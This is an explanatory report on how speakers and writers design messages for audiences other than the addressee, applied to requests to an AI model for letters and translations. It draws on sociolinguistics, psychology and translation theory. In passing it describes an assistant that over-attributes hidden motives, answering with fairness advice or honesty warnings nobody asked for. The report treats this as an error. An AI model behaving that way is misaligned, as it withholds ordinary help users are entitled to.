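# Inferring the true audience behind a request for persuasive or translated content

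## What does it mean for a message to have an audience other than its addressee?

People often ask an AI assistant for a message addressed to one party when they want someone else to react. Suppose a tenant has had no heating for three weeks and asks an assistant for a firm letter to the landlord. The tenant will send the letter and also post it in the residents' group chat, hoping that the neighbours, whose flats are cold too, will start complaining as well. The tenant is the user, the landlord is the stated addressee (the person named in the letter), and the neighbours are the true audience (the people whose reaction the user chiefly wants).

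The word "chiefly" matters in that definition. Another tenant might send the same letter and post it in the same group only to let the neighbours know that somebody has already written. That tenant mainly wants the boiler mended, so the landlord is both the stated addressee and the true audience, and the neighbours are just further readers. The two cases differ in what each tenant wants, but the letters could match word for word, so an assistant that sees only the request may find nothing in it to tell them apart.

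Sociologists and linguists encountered a version of this problem in spoken conversation and decided that the terms "speaker" and "listener" were too imprecise. Their more precise terms also apply fairly well to written messages.

### Who produces the words

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divides the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed by them. In most conversation one person fills all three roles, so the differences are easy to miss. They become clear when someone reads a deposition aloud or interprets a speech live. Goffman adds that the person giving the speech is often using a speechwriter's text, in which case the interpreter, the speechwriter and the person at the podium each fill a different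 part of the speaker's role.

The tenant sends the letter, and it states the tenant's position on the boiler, so the tenant is both animator and principal. The assistant takes no position on the boiler but does most of the author's work by choosing the words. Goffman's author also chooses the sentiments, and the tenant did that part by asking for something firm. In a transformation request, the user does more of the author's work by supplying a text for the assistant to translate, summarise or rework. A tenant who pastes in a finished letter and asks for it in Polish has already chosen what to say and how to say it, and the assistant chooses only the Polish wording.

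Goffman was writing about people, so applying his terms to software requires some care. Jack Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* treats the division of the speaker as the core of Goffman's account, and discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's proposal to extend it to all forms of human action. Even that extension does not cover chatbots. But applying the terms to them here assumes little. Goffman already described the animator more as a functional point in a communication system than as a social role, and one can say that a program composed a letter without saying that the program meant it.

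The split is useful because it separates producing words from answering for them. In *Interactive Footing* (2007), Charles Goodwin analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don once said. Ann speaks the words, so she is the animator. Don constructed the phrase, and in telling the story Ann holds him accountable for it. Neighbours who read the tenant's letter will likewise hold the tenant accountable for it, and most will never think about who or what drafted it.

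In Goffman's scheme, a principal always speaks in some capacity, and often as "we". If the assistant writes "we have had no heat for three weeks" in the tenant's letter, the tenant now speaks for the building. The neighbours, who were part of the audience, become part of the principal and are committed to a complaint they may not have agreed to make.

### Who receives them

*Language style as audience design* (1984), by the sociolinguist Allan Bell, divides listeners more neatly than Goffman did. Bell sorts the people who hear an utterance into four roles, according to whether the speaker knows they are there, ratifies them (accepts them as party to the exchange), and addresses them.

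| Role | Known | Ratified | Addressed | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes | The landlord |
| Auditor | yes | yes | no | The neighbours, if the letter has a line copying in the group |
| Overhearer | yes | no | no | The neighbours, if the tenant posts the letter with no such line |
| Eavesdropper | no | no | no | A stranger who gets a screenshot that the tenant never expected to travel |

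The neighbours appear twice because their role depends on the tenant's wording. They read the same complaint on the same phones either way, but a line copying them in makes them participants.

Bell and Goffman use "eavesdropper" differently. Goffman distinguishes eavesdroppers, who listen on purpose, from overhearers, who listen by accident. Bell calls anyone the speaker does not know about an eavesdropper, whether or not they meant to listen. Bell's definition suits writing better, since writers can plan only for the readers they know of.

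Bell's speaker is one person with one state of knowledge, but when the tenant writes through an assistant, the tenant knows about the group chat and the assistant may not. Bell observes that eavesdroppers cannot affect a speaker's style because, by definition, the speaker doesn't know about them. If the tenant never mentions the group, the neighbours are eavesdroppers as far as the assistant is concerned. Unless the assistant guesses that they will read the letter, it will write for the landlord alone, however much the tenant cares about the neighbours.

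None of the four roles is equivalent to the true audience. Bell's roles describe a person's relation to the utterance, while the true audience depends on whose reaction the user wants, so it can fall in any role the speaker knows is occupied. Bell expects the addressee to count most in ordinary talk but grants that an auditor sometimes matters more to the speaker, and he thinks mass media reverse the usual order. His example is Jimmy Carter's interview with Robert Scheer of *Playboy* during the 1976 presidential campaign. On the way out, Carter made some remarks about lust in coarse language. They were acceptable to Scheer, the addressee, and to the magazine's regular readers, who were in effect auditors. But in an election year nearly the whole country was overhearing, and religious supporters who would never have opened the magazine heard about the remarks too. Bell notes that when such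 eavesdroppers come to light, Carter is embarrassed and they are not. A tenant who puts a joke in the letter to amuse the neighbours takes the same risk on a smaller scale.

In *Dialogue théâtral vs conversations ordinaires* (1996), the French linguist Catherine Kerbrat-Orecchioni uses the term "trope communicationnel" (communicational trope) for any case where a speaker addresses one person but really means the words for another. She finds it in everyday talk but thinks it especially frequent in theatre, where the characters speak to one another and the whole dialogue is meant for the audience. At the start of Molière's *Les Fourberies de Scapin*, Octave asks Silvestre whether his father is coming back, whether he arrives this morning, and whether he means to marry Octave off. Silvestre either says yes or repeats the last words of the question. The spectators learn the plot from this exchange,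 though neither man learns anything from it.

### Open, hidden and harmful

The familiar cases of this mismatch are mostly open and innocent. Campaigners address an open letter to a minister and publish it because they want the public to read it. A novelist dedicates a book to a parent in a note that every buyer can read. A restaurant owner who answers a one-star review very politely is often writing for people who will look the place up later, and the reviewer can tell. Goffman mentions the lawyer who examines a witness before a jury. He also suggests that people who let out small cries such as "Oops!" among strangers when something goes wrong are looking for overhearers.

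Parliaments go further and require this mismatch. In the *2024 Statement for New Members*, Lindsay Hoyle, who presides over the British House of Commons, told MPs to address the Chair rather than each other, and to consider how their words affect others who follow the proceedings. Canada's House of Commons has a similar rule. In a November 2025 sitting, the occupant of the Chair reminded members that they may not call one another "you" in English or use the French equivalent (openparliament.ca, 2025). Everyone in the building understands that an MP who attacks a minister is formally speaking to the Chair, and that the minister may not be the true audience either. Cornelia Ilie's *Identity co-construction in parliamentary discourse practices* describes MPs as addressing the chamber, reporters, visitors and television viewers at once, constantly aware that they are performing for all of them.

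There is less agreement on what to call those distant viewers. *Speech roles revisited*, a chapter by Naomi Truan (2021), considers both "overhearers" and "targets" as terms for a parliament's absent audience, and works towards defining the target as a speech role separate from the addressee. A separate term is useful partly because a speaker can appeal to people while only mentioning them. Truan's book examines third-person forms used this way in the British, German and French parliaments. A sentence in the tenant's letter such as "the families in this building deserve hot water" would work the same way. On its face it informs the landlord, but the families reading it can tell that the tenant is also talking to them.

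Sometimes the speaker does hide the other audience. Goffman uses "collusion" for side communication that the parties try to conceal. One method he lists is using allusive words that seem meant for everyone but carry an extra meaning only some will catch. Political dog whistles work this way. Innuendo is similar in that a speaker adds an obvious but deniable meaning, usually an insulting one, to words directed at someone else.

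The tenant's letter shows why we can't safely assume that a second audience is hidden, or that a hidden audience is a sign of bad intent.

A second audience is anybody beyond the stated addressee whom the writer expects to read the message. If a tenant's letter to a landlord ends with "copied to the residents' group", it has a second audience but doesn't hide it. A hidden audience is one that the writer keeps from somebody with a part in the exchange, usually the addressee. The tenant might write what looks like a private letter while planning to show it to a housing tribunal later, as proof of having complained in time. The landlord doesn't know about the tribunal, but keeping a record is a respectable purpose. A harmful purpose is an aim to injure or wrong someone, and it doesn't require a second audience. For example, a tenant might privately threaten to invent a criminal accusation unless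 the landlord pays. A message can also be harmful when its whole audience is disclosed, as when the tenant sends the group a letter containing a made-up story of theft. Whether a message has a second audience, whether that audience is hidden, and whether the purpose is harmful are therefore separate questions.

An audience that is missing from the prompt may still be visible to everyone involved in the dispute. A tenant who asks for "a firm letter to my landlord" without mentioning the neighbours' group chat is not necessarily hiding the neighbours from the landlord, who may be a member of the group. Users leave out many details because they are in a hurry or see no reason why a drafting tool would need them.

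### Two reasons to care, and one to hold back

An assistant might care about the true audience just to do the job well. The landlord knows when the boiler failed and how many emails have gone unanswered, but the neighbours may not. A letter meant to persuade the neighbours has to include this history while still reading as a letter to the landlord. Kerbrat-Orecchioni notes that playwrights face the same problem, because spectators start out knowing less than the characters do, and the author must catch them up without making the characters tell each other things they already know. The letter could also reveal too much to the neighbours. The tenant might mention a child's asthma to the landlord to explain the urgency, but not want forty neighbours to read about it.

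The other reason is possible harm to people outside the conversation. If the letter falsely accuses the landlord, the harm to the landlord grows with each neighbour who believes it, and those neighbours have also been misled. An assistant that considers only the named recipient could miss both harms.

But an assistant may guess wrong. Goffman remarks that speakers often cannot state precisely what they meant, and that listeners who think they know precisely will probably be a little off. He is describing people in the same room, who can also see where the speaker looks, and he holds that glances alone often show which listener a remark is for. An assistant usually has only a few typed lines. From those it might wrongly conclude that the tenant wants to humiliate the landlord. This report calls that error over-attribution, which means assigning a person a hidden motive that the evidence does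 not support. A tenant who only wanted a working boiler would then get advice about fairness to landlords, or a letter that isn't firm.

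## How do speakers shape a message for people they are not addressing?

An assistant that has only a few typed lines can still look at how they are worded. Most people talk differently to a bank than to a sister. If they also change how they talk when a third person is in the room, a text might carry traces of readers it never mentions, such as the neighbours in the case of the tenant's letter. Sociolinguists have measured how much speakers adjust to the people around them, and psychologists have studied how speakers inform or mislead those people. Both groups call this adjustment audience design, which means shaping language to fit whoever will hear or read it.

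### The same newsreader on two stations

Allan Bell came to the subject by studying radio news in Auckland in the 1970s. New Zealand's public broadcaster ran two stations from the same studios with the same newsreaders. YA, the national station, had listeners of higher social status than ZB, the local one. Bell counted how often each reader softened a "t" between two vowels, which makes "writer" sound like "rider". To New Zealanders this sounds informal and somewhat American. All four readers he charted softened the "t" more often on ZB than on YA. Hoenisch (1996) puts the typical change at 15 percent in *Sociolinguistics of the News Media*, a critical essay on the study.

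The comparison is useful because little changed except the audience. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell says that the institution, genre, mix of topics, studio and attention that newsreaders paid to their speech all stayed the same. Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects and Style*, add that the newsreaders often had the same script. Since the topic and setting were the same, they couldn't explain a difference between the broadcasts, so Bell concluded that the audience was responsible.

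The main rival explanation at the time came from the linguist William Labov, who proposed that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech. Bell found it implausible that a newsreader would pay more attention for one station than for the other, several times a day. He also reanalyzed one speaker's results from an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through headphones so that people couldn't hear themselves, and sometimes had them face away from the interviewer. For the "th" in words like "thing", facing away cut the standard pronunciation by 24 points without noise and 9 points with it, while the noise had no consistent effect. But the noise mattered more for the "th" in "them", so the experiment doesn't rule out Labov's explanation.

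Arguing by elimination is risky because the list of possible causes may be incomplete. Nikolas Coupland, another sociolinguist, made this objection to the radio study, and Hoenisch suggests a missing cause, a house style that the station imposes on its newsreaders. Hoenisch concedes that a station is less likely to have a rule about softened "t"s than one about contractions such as "isn't". He also points out that a station may choose a style to attract the listeners it wants, whoever is listening now, in which case the style would be evidence of the audience it hopes for.

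In the study, YA's newsreaders were moving towards upper-class British pronunciation, which their listeners mostly didn't use themselves but expected on the news. Anyone who inferred from the broadcasts how those listeners talked at home would have been wrong.

Coupland's own recordings of an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency show the adjustment happening face to face. The assistant's unskilled working-class clients softened their "t"s 80 percent of the time, and her professional clients never did. She softened hers 67 percent of the time with the unskilled workers and 26 percent with the professionals. Coupland judged the assistant's pronunciation to be nearly as good a guide to a client's occupation as the client's own speech.

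That guess would have failed when she spoke to a colleague. She dropped the "h" from words like "house" about 35 percent of the time with her lower-status clients and 60 percent of the time with her workmates, even when they were discussing work. Bell observes that closeness affects style in much the same way as low status, so a relaxed manner might mean that the listener is a labourer or a friend. People also tend to sound more standard when they talk about education or jobs, and Bell suggests that they associate those subjects with teachers and employers. In Ellen Douglas-Cowie's research in a Northern Irish village, one speaker changed three features of pronunciation by 2 to 9 percent when speaking to an English stranger and by 19 to 34 percent when the subject changed.

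### Listeners who are only present

The neighbours in the tenant's case are auditors or overhearers, not addressees, so the effect of their mere presence matters more. Bell claims these listeners influence a speaker's style in the same direction as addressees do, but less strongly, and his best evidence is about auditors.

Derek Bickerton recorded a Hawaiian man, whom he called Sailor, speaking a mixture of creole and standard English. When Sailor talked to Bickerton instead of a friend, three features of his grammar moved an average of 62 percent towards standard English. When Bickerton sat in while Sailor talked with a group of friends, they moved 29 percent. Mats Thelander found a similar ratio in Sweden, with an average shift of 28 percent when people spoke to a stranger and 12 percent when a stranger was only present.

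Some features don't change in response to auditors. One of Douglas-Cowie's villagers shifted toward the standard pronunciation of "-ing" by 61 percent when speaking to the English stranger and by 37 percent when he was only listening. On another feature, the same villager shifted 26 percent when speaking to the stranger and not at all when he was listening, so a reader who looked only at that feature would miss the stranger's presence as a listener.

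Bell had no measurements of this kind for overhearers. He suggested that each step away from the speaker might halve the effect, but called the idea "pure supposition". He did have cases in which people switched languages. In Oberwart, an Austrian town where many people spoke both Hungarian and German, Susan Gal found that bilinguals always switched to German when someone who knew only German joined them. Overhearers had less influence. A group at an Oberwart inn switched to German when people at a nearby table asked them to, but a group of Gaelic speakers in a bar in East Sutherland, Scotland, refused a similar request to switch to English.

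The choice of language is therefore a much clearer sign of an extra listener than small changes in style. If the tenant copies in a neighbour who reads only Polish, the tenant has a reason to add a Polish version. Copying in a neighbour who reads English may not visibly change the letter.

### Speaking towards people who are absent

Speakers can also adjust to people who cannot hear them. In what Bell calls "referee design", a speaker moves away from the addressee's way of talking and towards that of an absent group the speaker identifies with, whom Bell calls the referees.

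One of Bell's examples comes from Jenny Cheshire's study of teenagers in Reading, England. Most of the boys she recorded used more standard grammar with a teacher than with their friends. But one boy, who had just come back to school after months of truancy, used far more nonstandard forms with the teacher than at other times. Bell interprets this as the boy siding with his friends against the school by speaking to the teacher as though he were talking to his friends, who weren't part of the conversation.

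Bell treats this sort of shift as a challenge to the person being addressed, so the boy was probably after a reaction from the teacher, which would make the teacher his true audience even though his grammar reflects his friends. Sometimes the group a speaker imitates is also the true audience. A politician who slips into a local accent during a televised debate may be identifying with voters at home and also hoping that they are watching, though the accent alone can't show whether the politician has that hope.

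Referee design also explains why a speaker may talk differently to the same people on different occasions. John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox tested Bell's theory on interviews with an African American teenager they called Foxy Boston. As the theory predicts, she generally used more features of African American Vernacular English with African American interviewers than with a white one. In one interview with the same African American pair, however, she used two of those features less than expected. Wolfram and Schilling report that this interview was less relaxed, that she was attending a mostly white high school, and that she had recently been on programmes that promoted standard English as a way of getting ahead. She may have been speaking with people from the school and the programmes in mind. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, and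 with enough absent groups to choose from, one could explain almost any result.

Bell says researchers can interpret such shifts but not predict them, and he advises ruling out an ordinary response to the situation before looking for a referee. The same order would suit an assistant. If a letter to a landlord sounds stiff, for example, that is most likely because people write formally to landlords.

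Later researchers gave more weight to speakers' own purposes. Coupland complained that audience design overstates the listener's role at the speaker's expense. Bell (2016), in *A Brief History of Style, and its Contribution to 21st-century Sociolinguistic Theory*, describes how, from the 1990s, the field turned towards what speakers choose to do with style, and argues for considering those choices together with the social constraints on speakers. If people also use style to present themselves, a striking turn of phrase may be evidence about the writer but not about who will read it.

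### Informing everyone at once

Speakers adjust more than pronunciation and grammar. In *Hearers and speech acts* (1982), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argue that a speaker who makes a request of one person also informs all the participants in the conversation that the request is being made. Earlier theories of speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as promising or requesting) had mostly considered a speaker and one hearer.

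Suppose the tenant meets the landlord on the stairs while a neighbour, Priya, is standing with them. The tenant says to the landlord, "Ask Priya to show you her radiators as well."

1. The tenant requests something of the landlord, who is the only person the words ask to do anything.
2. The tenant also intends Priya to understand that the tenant is making this request. Clark and Carlson call this act an "informative". It is directed at everybody taking part, the landlord included.
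3. The request works by means of the informative. The landlord and Priya both learn what the tenant wants from the landlord, and the landlord, as the person addressed, takes it as a request.
4. Priya now knows that the landlord may ask to see her radiators, and that the tenant meant her to know. She can work out that the tenant would like her to agree. By making a request of the landlord, the tenant has indirectly made one of Priya.

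None of this is hidden from the landlord, who can follow every step, including the last, and may well find it reasonable. If a man on the floor above hears the remark, he may draw the same conclusions, but the tenant has not informed him in Clark and Carlson's sense because the tenant didn't intend him to recognise anything. Bell notes that, in Clark and Carlson's account, speakers can also plan for overhearers and may want them to understand or misunderstand what is said.

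The same analysis fits a letter to a landlord with the neighbours copied in. "Please confirm that you will repair the heating in every flat" asks the landlord for something and tells the neighbours that someone has asked. It may also invite them to press for the same thing. An assistant that noticed the copy line could word the sentence for both the landlord and the neighbours without suspecting the user of anything.

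### Concealing and pretending

To keep an overhearer from understanding, a speaker needs to know something about what the overhearer knows. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, give the example of pointing at an empty chair and saying "That woman is named Veronica." The sentence makes sense to anyone who knows that a particular woman was just sitting there, and may baffle anyone else. Psychologists call the knowledge that a speaker and listener share their common ground. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a speaker as trying to add what she says to it.

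Clark and Edward Schaefer tested deliberate concealment in *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987). Pairs of friends discussed pictures of places on their university campus while another student listened. One friend had to get the other to put the pictures in the right order without letting the listener know which was which. The friends relied on what Clark and Schaefer call private keys, things they both knew and the listener did not, such as something that had once happened to them at one of the places. This only partly worked, because the listener also knew the campus and could sometimes identify a picture anyway.

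A private key, meaning a reference chosen so that outsiders won't understand it, is hard for an outsider to detect because ordinary references to shared experience look the same. "The place we went after the exam" might be an attempt to shut someone out or the shortest way to name a café. An assistant reading a message between two friends is in the same position as that outsider, but may also be unfamiliar with the campus.

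Overhearers are at a disadvantage even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark had one person describe abstract shapes so that a partner could arrange them in order. Other people who tried to arrange the shapes while overhearing the conversation did worse than the partner, even if they had heard every word from the beginning. Only the partner could ask questions until the description made sense. An assistant that reads a pasted email thread has the same handicap, although it can ask the user questions.

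For *Ostensible invitations* (1990), Ellen Isaacs and Clark collected and compared examples of sincere invitations and ones that the speaker didn't expect the other person to accept. The insincere ones tended to be vague about time and place. Speakers often hedged them, or made them only after the other person had more or less asked, and didn't press when the person declined. Isaacs and Clark argue that both sides normally recognise the pretence and play along with it. The speaker's real purpose is usually something like showing goodwill, which the invitation does even if it is declined.

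Because the study collected examples rather than running a controlled experiment, it shows what such invitations can look like but not how often a vague invitation is insincere. Busy people who mean an invitation can also be vague about dates. But the study does show that a message can have an unstated purpose that its addressee understands. If a user asks for "a nice note saying we must have them over some time", an assistant that proposes three dates has misread the request, and one that warns the user about honesty has misread it even more badly.

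### How reliably people adjust

All of this assumes that speakers keep track of what their listeners know. William Horton and Boaz Keysar questioned that assumption in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996). In their experiment, speakers described a moving shape on a screen so that a listener could identify it. The speaker could also see a second shape, such as a larger circle beside a small target, and knew that the listener could see it in some trials but not in others. Calling the target "the small circle" helps only if the listener can also see the larger one.

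Speakers with no time limit compared one shape with the other more often when the listener could see both. When they had to start speaking quickly, the difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan an utterance from their own point of view and then correct it for the listener if they have time. Their view also casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence. The speaker knows everything that the two people both know, so a remark that suits the listener may just be what the speaker would have said to anyone.

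Other psychologists disagreed about how far the result extends. A shape on half of a screen is a minor piece of common ground that speakers have only just learned, and they may be better at remembering that a friend has met their sister. The listener's behaviour also matters. In an earlier experiment by Paula Brown and Gary Dell, people retold short stories to a listener who was secretly working with the researchers. They mentioned an unusual weapon, such as an ice pick, about as often whether or not the listener could see a picture of it. Calion Lockridge and Susan Brennan repeated the task in 2002 with listeners who didn't know the stories, and speakers mentioned the unusual object more often, and earlier in the sentence, when the listener had no picture. So people can adjust early when the listener needs them to, and Horton and Keysar's result is best taken as evidence that they don't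 always do so when hurried.

A tenant who spends an evening on a letter has time to correct it for both the landlord and the neighbours, but a tenant who types a hurried prompt to an assistant may forget to mention the neighbours. This may be the same mistake that Horton and Keysar's speakers made when they failed to allow for what their listeners couldn't see.

### Imagined readers

Online, even the writer may not know who the readers are. In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (2011), Alice Marwick and danah boyd asked Twitter users whom they pictured when they posted. Some named friends or fans, and some said they wrote for themselves. Marwick and boyd call these pictured readers the "imagined audience." They use "context collapse" to describe how a social network brings together groups a person would normally talk to separately, so that a joke for old schoolfriends also reaches an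 employer and an aunt.

Writers also often badly underestimate the size of their audience. In *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (2013), Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared Facebook users' estimates with the site's own records. Users typically guessed that a post had reached about 27 percent of its actual audience. Likes and comments were a poor guide to audience size, so users had little opportunity to correct their estimates.

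Speakers can adjust to the listener they expect rather than the one they have. Bell describes an experiment by Leslie Beebe in which Thai speakers talked to two interviewers who both spoke standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. With the ethnically Chinese interviewer, the speakers moved towards Chinese-influenced vowels, although she didn't use them. Writers can do the same, so a text's style is at best evidence of the readers the writer had in mind. Those readers may be neither the people who will read the text nor the ones whose reaction the writer most wants.

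Bell says a newsreader's style alone was usually enough to tell which Auckland station they were broadcasting on. But he was choosing among a few known stations and had counted the same sounds many times. An assistant reading one letter has only a few clues and no list of possible audiences, and a detail in the letter helps only if writers include it much more often for one audience than for another. Suppose a tenant's draft lists every unanswered email, which the landlord already has. The list might be meant for the neighbours, but people also include one to sound firm, or because complaint letters usually do. A line such as "as those of us on the third floor know" is better evidence, since it makes little sense unless the tenant is thinking of the third floor.

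Clues like these are available only when the user supplies some text, as in a transformation request, where the assistant can examine the tenant's own wording. If the tenant just asks for a firm letter, the style will be mostly the assistant's, and the assistant couldn't learn anything about the neighbours by studying it.

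## Why would someone want a translation its readers cannot read?

The language of a message seems a better clue to its readers than its style, since people rarely have something translated unless they know somebody who will read it. But people also order Latin mottos for school crests and Sanskrit tattoos, knowing that hardly anyone who sees the words will understand them. A residents' group might publish its appeal to the city council in English and eleven other languages. Some residents may need those versions, but councillors who read only English will also notice how many communities the group includes.

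Performative translation here means translation that someone wants mainly because people who can't read it will see it. The residents' appeal would count if the group wanted to impress the councillors more than it wanted to reach the residents.

This is only a working definition, because translation scholars also use "performative" in several other senses. The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying the words carries out the act, as when a chair says "I declare the meeting open." In the chapter *Texts belong*, Anthony Pym starts from Austin's sense and argues that such utterances normally no longer carry out the act when translated. An interpreter who repeats the chair's sentence in French only reports that the meeting is open. Pym makes an exception for Pope John Paul II's Christmas blessings, since each language version blesses a different group of people.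 Robinson, in *Performative Linguistics*, treats translating itself as doing things with words, while Uwajeh (1994), in *The case for a performative translatology*, describes the translation process as a performance. Wolf (2017), in *A “Performative Turn” in Translation Studies?*, observes that fields increasingly differ in how they use these terms.

The definition here is closest to the everyday sense of "performative", which describes a gesture made for show, but it implies no criticism. The Christmas blessings could partly fit this definition. A viewer who knows only Italian may take the many languages as a sign of the Church's reach, while Polish viewers can still receive the Polish greeting as a blessing.

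### Making purpose part of translation

In the late 1970s the German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed skopos theory, named after the Greek word for purpose, which holds that a translation's purpose should govern how it is translated. Schäffner's *Skopos theory* gives his formula as IA(Trl) = f(Sk), meaning that translating is a human action and a function of its skopos. The client's needs determine the purpose, and two rules rank below it. The coherence rule requires that the intended users can understand the translation, given their knowledge and situation. The fidelity rule ranks last and requires only that the translation keep some relationship to the source text.

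On this view, no text has a single correct translation. A contract might need a close translation for a court and a loose one for a manager who only wants to know what it costs. Every commission should therefore state, or at least imply, a purpose. A user who types "put this into Persian" hasn't stated one, so an assistant has to supply it, and will normally assume that the user wants Persian readers to understand the English text.

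Performative translation exposes a gap in Vermeer's rules. If the purpose is to impress people who can't read Persian, a paragraph of convincing nonsense in Persian script would achieve it. The coherence rule wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only the intended users, who couldn't understand the words anyway. The fidelity rule is too weak to help. Anyone who thinks the Persian should still be good needs a reason other than the client's purpose.

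Christiane Nord (2018), a later scholar in this tradition, known as functionalism, distinguishes two purposes a translation can serve, documentary and instrumental, in *A functional typology of translations*. A documentary translation is a text about another text. When a newspaper translates a foreign politician's speech fairly literally, its readers learn what the politician told somebody else. Nord compares readers of some documentary translations to observers listening to two strangers talk. An instrumental translation addresses its readers directly, as a translated computer manual does, and they may never notice that it is a translation.

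A translator can switch from one kind of translation to the other without meaning to. Nord's example is a tourist leaflet about Munich's food that opens with a proverb familiar to German readers, literally "Love passes through the stomach." The French translator attributed it to "a German proverb", so French readers learned something about Germany. The Spanish and Portuguese versions called it a well-known saying, which must have puzzled readers who had never heard it.

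Juliane House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, makes a related distinction between overt and covert translation. Readers of an overt translation know that the original was for other people, and House says they can "eavesdrop" on it. A covert translation serves the same purpose as the original and reads like a text first written in the new language. To achieve this, the translator may apply what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting things like directness to suit the new readers. House thinks translators should assume that two cultures are compatible unless they have evidence otherwise, and should examine any supposed difference carefully before changing the meaning to allow for it. Baumgarten's 2026 encyclopaedia entry, *(C)overt translation*, still presents the distinction in much the same terms.

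Neither pair of categories quite covers performative translation. Nord and House have in mind people who are outsiders to the original but can read the translation. The outsiders in a performative translation cannot read the translation, though they may be able to read the original.

### What a language conveys to people who can't read it

Research on public signs is more helpful here, because passers-by see many signs they cannot read. Landry and Bourhis (1997), in *Linguistic Landscape and Ethnolinguistic Vitality*, propose that the languages on a region's signs have informational and symbolic functions. The informational function is roughly that people can tell from the signs which languages they can use there. The symbolic function concerns standing, which a person can grasp without understanding a word. The predominance of one language "can reflect the relative power and status" of competing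 groups (Landry and Bourhis, quoted in Budarina, 2015, *Linguistic Landscape Research*).

Landry and Bourhis studied how people perceive signs rather than the signs themselves. According to Gorter and Cenoz (2024), in *A Panorama of Linguistic Landscape Studies*, Landry and Bourhis combined questionnaires from 2,010 French-speaking students at more than 50 Canadian secondary schools. The students' answers about signs and advertising formed a separate factor from their other contact with the language. This suggests people notice which languages are on display, but it can't show what the people who put up the signs wanted.

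One sign can have both functions. Gorter and Cenoz describe Peter Backhaus's survey of almost 12,000 signs in Tokyo, about a fifth of which used more than one language. English appeared on 97.6 percent of those multilingual signs. Backhaus attributed the visibility of foreign languages to a growing number of foreign residents, an official policy of making the city more international, and a liking for the look of English. The growing number of foreign residents is a reason to inform people who read English, while the liking for its look applies just as well to people who don't read it.

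Documented cases of language choice in advertising and politics are similarly mixed. *A Tale of a City*, a study of signs in Cairo, finds that advertisers shape the city's signs more than official institutions do. Colloquial Egyptian Arabic addresses the wider public, while English symbolically divides the audience by social and economic class. An English billboard for new flats might attract buyers who read it and lead everyone else to assume that the flats are expensive. But the developer may simply have expected the buyers to prefer English, and a photograph of the billboard wouldn't show whether the effect on everyone else was intended.

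Protesters have at least as many possible audiences. In 2002 and 2003, residents of four streets in Barcelona's Raval neighbourhood hung protest banners in Catalan from their balconies. Gorter and Cenoz report that using Catalan attracted city hall's attention and helped bring improvements to the area. This is good evidence that officials were an audience for the choice of language, but weaker evidence that the residents chose Catalan to reach them. The case also only partly fits performative translation, because Catalan is an official language in Barcelona and many neighbours could read it.

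Protesters may hold up signs in a foreign language for reasons other than attracting foreign cameras. *YaskoT 7OKM EL3aSKaR* examines signs from sit-ins in Cairo and Alexandria in the summer of 2011. Its title is an Arabic slogan against military rule, spelled in Latin letters with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, so a sign's alphabet doesn't reliably show whether it is meant for locals or foreigners. The study found that handwritten signs were more linguistically diverse than printed ones. This links a sign's language to how it was made, but not to a particular motive. The makers may have wanted to reach foreign journalists, play with words for locals, or write in whatever language they liked.

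A politician's translated message can reach people who read the language even if it seems meant to impress people who don't. In January 2020 Donald Trump, then in his first term as US president, posted messages of support for Iranian protesters on Twitter in English and Persian. Persian speakers clearly read them. Iran blocked Twitter, but many Iranians used software to get around the block, and a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry publicly objected to Trump's use of the language. Trump may also have hoped to impress voters at home, since presumably few of his followers could read Persian.

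### A message to the people of Iran

Suppose a user with an English-language account wants to post a "message to the people of Iran" and asks an assistant to translate three sentences into Persian: "We stand with you. Your courage inspires the world. You are not alone." The message is addressed to the people of Iran. They might be its true audience, or it might be meant for the account's English-speaking followers, who will see Persian script and think well of the user for making the effort.

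| Choice | If Persian readers matter most | If English-speaking followers matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Formal for an organisation, perhaps closer to speech for an individual | Followers can't tell the difference, so standard written Persian will do |
| Length | May need a line explaining who "we" are | Short enough to fit on an image |
| English original | Optional | Needed, or followers won't know what the post means |
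| Translated back into English | Natural Persian matters more than a close match | A close match helps, since followers may press the "translate" button |
| Accuracy | Essential | Essential |

A natural Persian translation of "We stand with you" can look wrong to a follower who checks it by machine. The usual Persian verb for standing, *istādan*, can also mean stopping, so a word-for-word version sounds odd. A Persian speaker would more naturally write *dar kenār-e shomā hastim*, "we are at your side". Machine-translated back into English, that won't quite match the original, and a suspicious follower might wonder why. The word-for-word version might translate back perfectly and still read badly to every Iranian who sees it.

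The natural version is the better choice for this sentence under both readings, because Iranians get proper Persian and the followers get a back-translation that means the same thing as the English beside it. In other sentences, the two audiences' needs differ more. For example, the Persian for "thank you" can be a phrase that literally means "may your hand not hurt." If the message thanked people for their efforts, a plainer word for thanks would be less warm but would keep its meaning better in a clumsy machine translation.

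The true audience affects what should accompany the wording more than the wording itself. Iranians who have never heard of the account may need to be told who is standing with them, which its followers already know. A user who wants an image to share will care about how much space the Persian takes up. An assistant could offer an extra line or a shorter version, but it shouldn't add or cut anything without telling the user, who will be held to the message.

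These features are also poor clues to what the user wants. A short Persian text with English beside it suits Iranians abroad as well as English-speaking followers. Some Iranians abroad speak Persian at home but read it slowly, and they may well follow an English-language account. A user with Iranian friends might include the English so that everyone can join in. Someone who wants to reach people inside Iran may post on an English-language account because it is their only account, hoping that others will pass the message on.

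The translation should be accurate whoever the intended audience is. Persian readers may see the post even if the user never thinks about them, and some may have more at stake than the intended audience does. If "We stand with you", which expresses sympathy, were translated as "we will come to your aid", a protester could take it as a promise and run a risk because of it. The user's followers would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

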